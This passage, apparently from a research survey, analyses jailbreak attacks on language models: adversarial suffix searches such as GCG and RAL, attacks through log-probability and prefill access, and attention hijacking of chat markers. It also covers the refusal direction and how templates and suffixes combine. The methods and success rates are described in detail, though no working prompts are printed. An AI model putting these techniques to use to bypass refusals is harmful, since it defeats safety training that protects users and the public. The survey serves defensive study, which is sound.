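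The best method without gradients was RAL, which uses random numbers where PAL uses the gradient. Its average rank of about 5 was statistically indistinguishable from GCG's. RAL tries far fewer candidates per step than GCG, so it can take many more steps with the same compute. Gradients therefore seem to give an attacker less of an advantage than the early focus on GCG might suggest. The comparison also included the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which ranked below RAL.

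This ranking comes from long searches on bare requests, so it may not hold for hybrid attacks, which can use short searches that start with a template in place. The ranking changed little when Ben-Tov and Sharif cut the budget to 10¹⁷ or 3×10¹⁶ FLOPs, but the ranking at 10¹⁶ FLOPs had a correlation of only 0.58 with the full-budget ranking. A hybrid search of 200 iterations on Llama-3-8B uses about 1.3×10¹⁵ FLOPs, roughly an eighth of the smallest budget they tested.

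*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made suffix searches faster than I-GCG did from the same starting suffix. On Llama-2-7B, the average search fell from 604 iterations to 305, while the success rate rose from 68% to 92%. On Mistral-7B, the average fell from 406 iterations to 86. Each iteration took somewhat longer, so search time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of iterations, from an average of 57 minutes to between 31 and 36 on Llama-2-7B. Some of the saving comes from having fewer failed searches, which run to the limit.

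*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces one long search with several short ones and continues only the most promising. The time needed to find one suffix for use on many requests fell from 471 minutes to 195 for GCG and from 410 to 172 for I-GCG. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the new structure, but both versions make the same total number of updates, so they should need similar amounts of computation. Running the short searches in parallel could explain the difference. There is also reason for some caution about the results, because the caption of one appendix table describes its standard deviations as placeholders.

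### Access to the target

A search needs a way to measure whether a change helped, and the best signals come from parts of the model that ordinary users can't see.

| Access | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run any of these searches, or write the start of the reply |
| Log-probabilities for a whole target opening | Run gradient-free searches such as RAL |
| Log-probabilities for the first word | Run random search with a one-word target |
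| Prefilled replies | Write an agreeable opening without a search |
| Text replies only | Use templates, reuse suffixes from other models, or search with a judge's scores |

On a closed model, the provider decides what access an outsider gets, which is a bigger obstacle than the price of the queries. A search with 4,000 queries of 400 tokens each sends 1.6 million tokens, which would cost about $5, assuming a price of $3 per million. The provider could also notice thousands of nearly identical harmful requests.

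Providers have restricted some of this access. OpenAI has offered log-probabilities since December 2023. Two earlier attacks relied on a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI then changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported log-probabilities. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, this change made both attacks ineffective.

Anthropic once recommended prefilling in an older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, as a way to skip preambles, enforce a format or keep Claude in character. Support now depends on the model. Models without it return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply, according to Anthropic's API reference. The Claude 4.6 models do this, and cormierjohn reported the same error with Claude Opus 4.7 in a Databricks forum post, *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing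 assistant message*.

The 100% success rates that Andriushchenko and colleagues achieved on Claude by combining the template with prefilling therefore do not apply to these models, because outsiders can no longer run the attack. The models might still continue an agreeable opening if someone could supply one. Anyone can still do so on open-weight models. The random-search results on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o likewise apply only to models whose interface returns log-probabilities, and testers would have to check this for each current model.

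Without either kind of access, an attacker can still reuse a suffix found on another model. Xu and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B and sent them to four closed models. Their method succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 8% to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. Xiao and colleagues had much more success with suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded 45% of the time and those from their new method 57%.

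Xiao and colleagues' prompts also included a readable instruction on how to begin the reply, which may explain part of the difference. That would fit the transfer tests by Chu and colleagues, in which the readable text seemed to account for most of the attacks' success. However, the two studies used different requests, judges and models, and neither tested the closed models without a suffix.

An attacker who sees only text could also search by having a judge score each reply. When every reply is a refusal, the scores barely differ, so they give the search little guidance. A template could help by getting the model to comply partially or occasionally, so that some changes to the suffix score better than others.

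Restricting access makes a model harder to attack from outside but doesn't necessarily make it better at refusing. Developers have the weights of their own models, so they can run searches that outsiders can't. Comparing those results with attacks through the public interface would show how much of a model's apparent robustness comes from restricted access rather than refusal training.

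## What each part does inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine what happens inside it while it processes a prompt. Their measurements suggest that suffixes and readable jailbreaks weaken the same internal signal, which models depend on to refuse, but in partly different ways. Most of these studies looked at one kind of attack at a time, so they support some predictions about hybrids but provide little direct evidence.

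### The refusal direction

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept or a behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, had a single direction that controlled refusal.

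To find it, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and subtracted the average activations:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and for each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. These tokens are fixed markers in the chat format, and the model has read the whole request by the time it reaches them. They then kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

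Removing the direction from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that points along it:

x → x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. When Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

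The refusal direction does not account for all refusals. With it removed, Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests, but with only 22.6% when Meta's default safety instructions came first. Qwen 7B, whose default instructions are minimal, complied with 74.8% without them and 79.2% with them. Further tests suggested that the wording of the instructions did not fully explain the difference between the models. But if readable text can restore refusals after the direction is removed, a template might also reduce refusals without acting on the direction.

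Arditi and colleagues tested one optimized suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests with the suffix, without it, and with random strings of the same length. The activations at the last token before the reply pointed strongly along the refusal direction for plain requests and for requests with random strings. With the optimized suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions.

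The cause seemed to lie in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally took information from the request, but took it from the suffix instead when one was present.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on several models, which is stronger evidence than a single suffix on a single model. The three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, while the three least successful hardly changed it. Suffixes were also more likely to work on new prompts if they shifted the activations at right angles to that direction, so they probably do more than lower the refusal signal.

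It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for harm or danger instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), later work by Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the markers that follow. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect.

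### How suffixes take over the last positions

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines the shift in attention in much more detail, mainly on Gemma2-2B. In 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked the flow to the chat markers before the reply, but only some failed when they blocked the flow to the reply's opening words.

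To check whether the suffix matters at those markers only because it produces an agreeable opening, the researchers wrote the opening themselves and blocked the same flow again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. Prefilled openings also worked better with the suffixes than with filler. Andriushchenko and colleagues' template likewise raised success on Claude 3 models when the attacker had already written the opening, so both parts of a hybrid seem to do more than produce an agreeable opening.

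In a second experiment, the researchers did the reverse. They paired 300 failed prompts with successful ones for the same request and copied the attention outputs at the markers from each successful prompt into the failed one. This restored the jailbreak in most cases, even though the failed prompt's text stayed the same.

To measure how far a suffix takes over, they calculated its share of the total attention output Y at the last marker:

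dominance = (Y from suffix · Y) / |Y|².

The shares of all tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes were over 1.5 times as dominant as other text of similar length, including random words, instructions about style, and a handwritten order to begin by agreeing. In successful jailbreaks, the request's own share nearly vanished. The researchers call this hijacking. The handwritten order also hijacked the markers to some extent, so GCG suffixes differ from it in degree.

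The effect was stronger for suffixes that worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance at one of the later layers and its universality was 0.55. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The pattern held even among prompts that the model refused, so it was not just a by-product of compliance. A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

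Rewarding hijacking during the suffix search raised average universality from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. On Gemma-3-12B, however, the attention-based loss that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on single requests did not help, and a reward for moving away from the refusal direction raised median universality only slightly. Hijacking may be necessary but not sufficient for a suffix to be highly universal.

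The finding also led to a defense that, for each reply, finds the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the markers and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. It requires no training or knowledge of where a suffix begins. The researchers tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defense.

| Model | GCG success, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
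|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The suffixes were found by searching against the undefended models, so a search run with the defense in place might find more effective ones. The test also included no readable jailbreaks. Running a template through the same defense would show whether the template depends on the same few links.

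### Do readable jailbreaks leave the same trace?

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) compared GCG suffixes with readable attacks such as role-play, rules against refusing and distracting side tasks. For each type, it calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference in a middle layer's activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. If two types of attack work the same way, their vectors should be similar, and subtracting one type's vector from the model's activations should stop the other type of attack.

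The vectors all pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Ball and colleagues then took prompts that had succeeded and subtracted a vector from the activations while the model replied. The GCG vector stopped every jailbreak on the three models where they tested it, including the readable ones. Vectors from readable attacks usually left fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks working, and on two models the vector for one set of style rules stopped all of them, including GCG. A random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% working.

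This is the most direct evidence that suffixes and readable framings work through the same mechanism, but subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply push the model toward refusing. As the yoga example shows, a strong enough push in that direction makes a model refuse any request. The evidence would be stronger if subtracting the same vectors left answers to harmless requests unchanged. Part of the similarity could also come from adding any text to a request. Calculating vectors from harmless additions would test this.

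Ball and colleagues also measured how strongly the model represented each prompt as harmful, using a direction calculated from harmful and harmless questions. Most of the successful jailbreaks lowered this measure, but a larger drop did not reliably mean a higher success rate. A role-play prompt that succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen 14B lowered it relatively little. The prompts that lowered it most, which hid the request among harmless tasks, were not the most successful.

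Some framings may leave the model's recognition of harm intact but interfere with the refusal that would normally follow. *SpecCloak* (2026) cites a study by Chowdhury and colleagues in which role-play weakened the step from recognizing harm to refusing. *HARC* (2026) proposes that this is possible because the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in some layers, so a prompt could suppress one and leave the other in place. A suffix that draws attention away from the request might also lower the refusal signal, but by acting earlier and keeping information about the harm from reaching the markers.

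Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict the idea of a shared route in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt's last token whether the attack would succeed. On attack types included in the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for two others, compared with 50% for guessing.

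The probes did much worse on an attack type left out of training. Their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, although they noted that there could be a universal feature their probes couldn't detect.

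The two results may be compatible because the studies asked different questions. Every attack might move the activations by a common amount toward compliance, plus an amount specific to its type. Subtracting the common part would then stop all the attacks, as Ball and colleagues found. But a probe can use anything that predicts success in its training data. If role-play usually succeeds there and misspelled requests usually fail, the probe can score well by recognizing role-play, which would not help with an unfamiliar attack.

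The studies also used different models, and Kirch and colleagues' attacks were not tailored to any of the models. The most successful attack on each of their five models was readable. Their results are therefore mainly evidence of differences among readable jailbreaks, and weaker evidence of how these differ from a suffix optimized for the target model. Calculating jailbreak vectors for the same models and prompts would show whether the two findings conflict.

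### Why the first words matter so much

Both parts of a hybrid are often designed to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain why this is so effective. They found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Further into a harmful answer, the trained model's predictions are close to those of the base model, which had no safety training.

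The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(opening) × p(rest | opening).

Training can make harmful answers rare by reducing only the probability that the model opens with agreement. Suppose that probability falls from 50% to 0.01%, but the model still has a 90% chance of continuing with a harmful answer after such an opening. In ordinary use, the rate of harmful answers falls from 45% to 0.009%, but anyone who can force the opening still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

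Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People do not naturally write replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful start that could be penalized.

A refusal can also depend on just the first few tokens of the response. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but when Qi and colleagues began its replies with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. In the chat version, beginning the reply with five tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate from almost zero to 42%.

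Template rules and suffix searches can both exploit this by making an agreeable opening more likely. Once the model has written that opening, it should matter little whether a rule or a suffix produced it. Kwon (2026) supports this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, finding that a prefilled opening works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which a model without safety training also has. Other rules about form may help too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a single-letter answer suppresses refusal, even though a letter expresses no agreement.

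Qi and colleagues tested whether deeper training would help by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
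| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

After deeper training, prefilling almost stopped working, but GCG kept between a quarter and a half of its success. If the suffix only produced the opening, the training should have stopped both attacks. This result agrees with the blocking experiments on Gemma2, where the suffix still mattered after an opening was in place. Some of the difference may also come from GCG's search, which can adapt to the model it attacks in a way that fixed prefilled text can't. The tests did not include a handwritten template.

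More recent training methods extend the effect further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a method that introduces training examples in stages. The method suppressed harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and it also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

A model's activations may also indicate that its reply is harmful even when the model does not refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. Activations at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless text far better than activations at the reply's own words did, and the distinction became clearer as the reply got longer. Suffixes take over the same kind of marker before the reply starts. A defender could therefore check for harm again at a marker further from the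 suffix.

### Suffixes that carry meaning

The evidence so far concerns how suffixes disrupt processing, but some suffixes also contain recognizable instructions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Chaos*, noticed that models sometimes acted on fragments of these suffixes, for example by adopting a tone or format mentioned in the suffix. They asked a language model to interpret each suffix and then rewrite the request and suffix together as ordinary prose.

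The rewritten prompts often worked better than the originals on models not used in the search. The success rate against OpenAI's models rose by 45.5 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B as the translator. Average perplexity fell from about 2,000 to 14. The translations mostly contained instructions about style, structure and persona, which are also common in handwritten templates.

The choice of suffix affected the success rate. Li and colleagues translated five suffixes from each of five source models and tested them on GPT-4o mini. Translations of suffixes found on Llama 3.1 succeeded 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 32.4% for those found on Llama-2-7B. Even among the five from Llama 3.1, the rate ranged from 42.5% to 65.5%. If the translator had ignored the suffix and written its own jailbreak each time, the choice of suffix should have made little difference.

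The translator still contributed a good deal. It received the request and the desired opening, along with instructions to use its imagination. In the full version of the attack, rephrasing the request before translation raised the average success rate from 68.3% to 81.8%. Giving the translator random strings instead would show how much its success depends on the strings the search found.

Li and colleagues also added two style rules suggested by a translated suffix to the handwritten template of Andriushchenko and colleagues. With no suffix in the prompt, the template's success rate on 200 HarmBench requests rose from 60.5% to 73.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 92.5% to 96.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A search can therefore find something that a template lacks but could express in words. For suffixes like these, the readable and optimized parts differ partly in wording, and they could act on the model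 in the same way.

### What each account predicts for hybrids

Two parts may add much to each other even if they share a route, and they may combine poorly even if their routes are separate. Suppose, as in the earlier invented case, that a template alone succeeds on 30 of 100 requests and a suffix alone on 40.

| How the parts act | Template and suffix together |
|---|---|
| Both lower one refusal signal, and the reductions add up | 70% |
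| Both lower one refusal signal, but only the larger reduction counts | 40% |
| Each exploits its own weakness, independently | 58% |
| Each disables a different safeguard | 100% |

For the first row, suppose the strength of the refusal signal varies evenly from 0 to 10 across the requests, and the model complies when an attack lowers it to zero. A template that lowers it by 3 succeeds on 30 requests, and a suffix that lowers it by 4 succeeds on 40. Together they lower it by 7 and succeed on 70. In the second row, the template and suffix have the same effect, such as making the same opening likely, so doing it twice does not help.

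In the last row, the model has two safeguards and refuses if either is triggered. The template always disables the first and the suffix always disables the second. Alone, each succeeds only on requests that the remaining safeguard misses, but together they succeed on every request.

A hybrid that exceeds the independence benchmark of 58% could therefore work through either a shared route or separate ones. The strong combined results on Llama-3-8B, where the template alone never worked, fit both the first and last rows. The Gemma-3 result, which was close to the benchmark, is also inconclusive because a mixture of these mechanisms could produce the same rate.

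Outcomes for individual requests would help. In the first row, the template's 30 successes are all among the suffix's 40, while in the last row the two sets do not overlap. But some requests are easier than others, so some overlap is likely under any mechanism. A better test is to interfere with one route and see which part stops working. Weakening the suffix's links to the chat markers should remove the suffix's contribution under every account, but would also disable the template if both depended on those links. R2D2 resisted suffixes but was vulnerable to one of the templates, so a defense can affect the two unequally, but this result does not identify the internal difference responsible.

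### Measurements on hybrid prompts

Few of these measurements exist for prompts that contain both parts. JBShield's success against the attack that combines a template with random search shows that the attack leaves a recognizable trace in the activations. But all of JBShield's examples of the attack contained both parts, so the trace could come from either the template or the suffix.

The warm-start experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* comes closest to measuring the template and suffix separately. The researchers started some searches from a handwritten order to agree and tracked hijacking as the search replaced its tokens. Hijacking was stronger in these searches than in ordinary GCG at both the start and the end, though it ended weaker than in searches that rewarded hijacking directly. Readable text and optimization can therefore both increase hijacking.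 But the search overwrote the readable text, so the finished prompt did not combine a template with a suffix.

Researchers have not yet compared the model's alignment with the refusal direction at the last marker when the same requests are run with neither part, with each part alone and with both. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) already uses this alignment at each layer to detect jailbreaks, so the measurement is routine. If the template alone lowered the alignment, but not enough to make the model comply, that would explain how a template with a 0% success rate can help the search for a suffix.

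A second measurement would be the suffix's dominance inside a long template. The hijacking results come from prompts in which a suffix of about 20 tokens followed a bare request. In a hybrid, the prompt also contains hundreds of tokens of rules, some of which also specify how the response should begin. The suffix might dominate less and still succeed because the template already makes the model more likely to comply, or it might hijack attention from the template's rules as well as from the request. The second possibility would explain how a suffix can make a good template less effective, as may have happened on Claude Instant 1.2.
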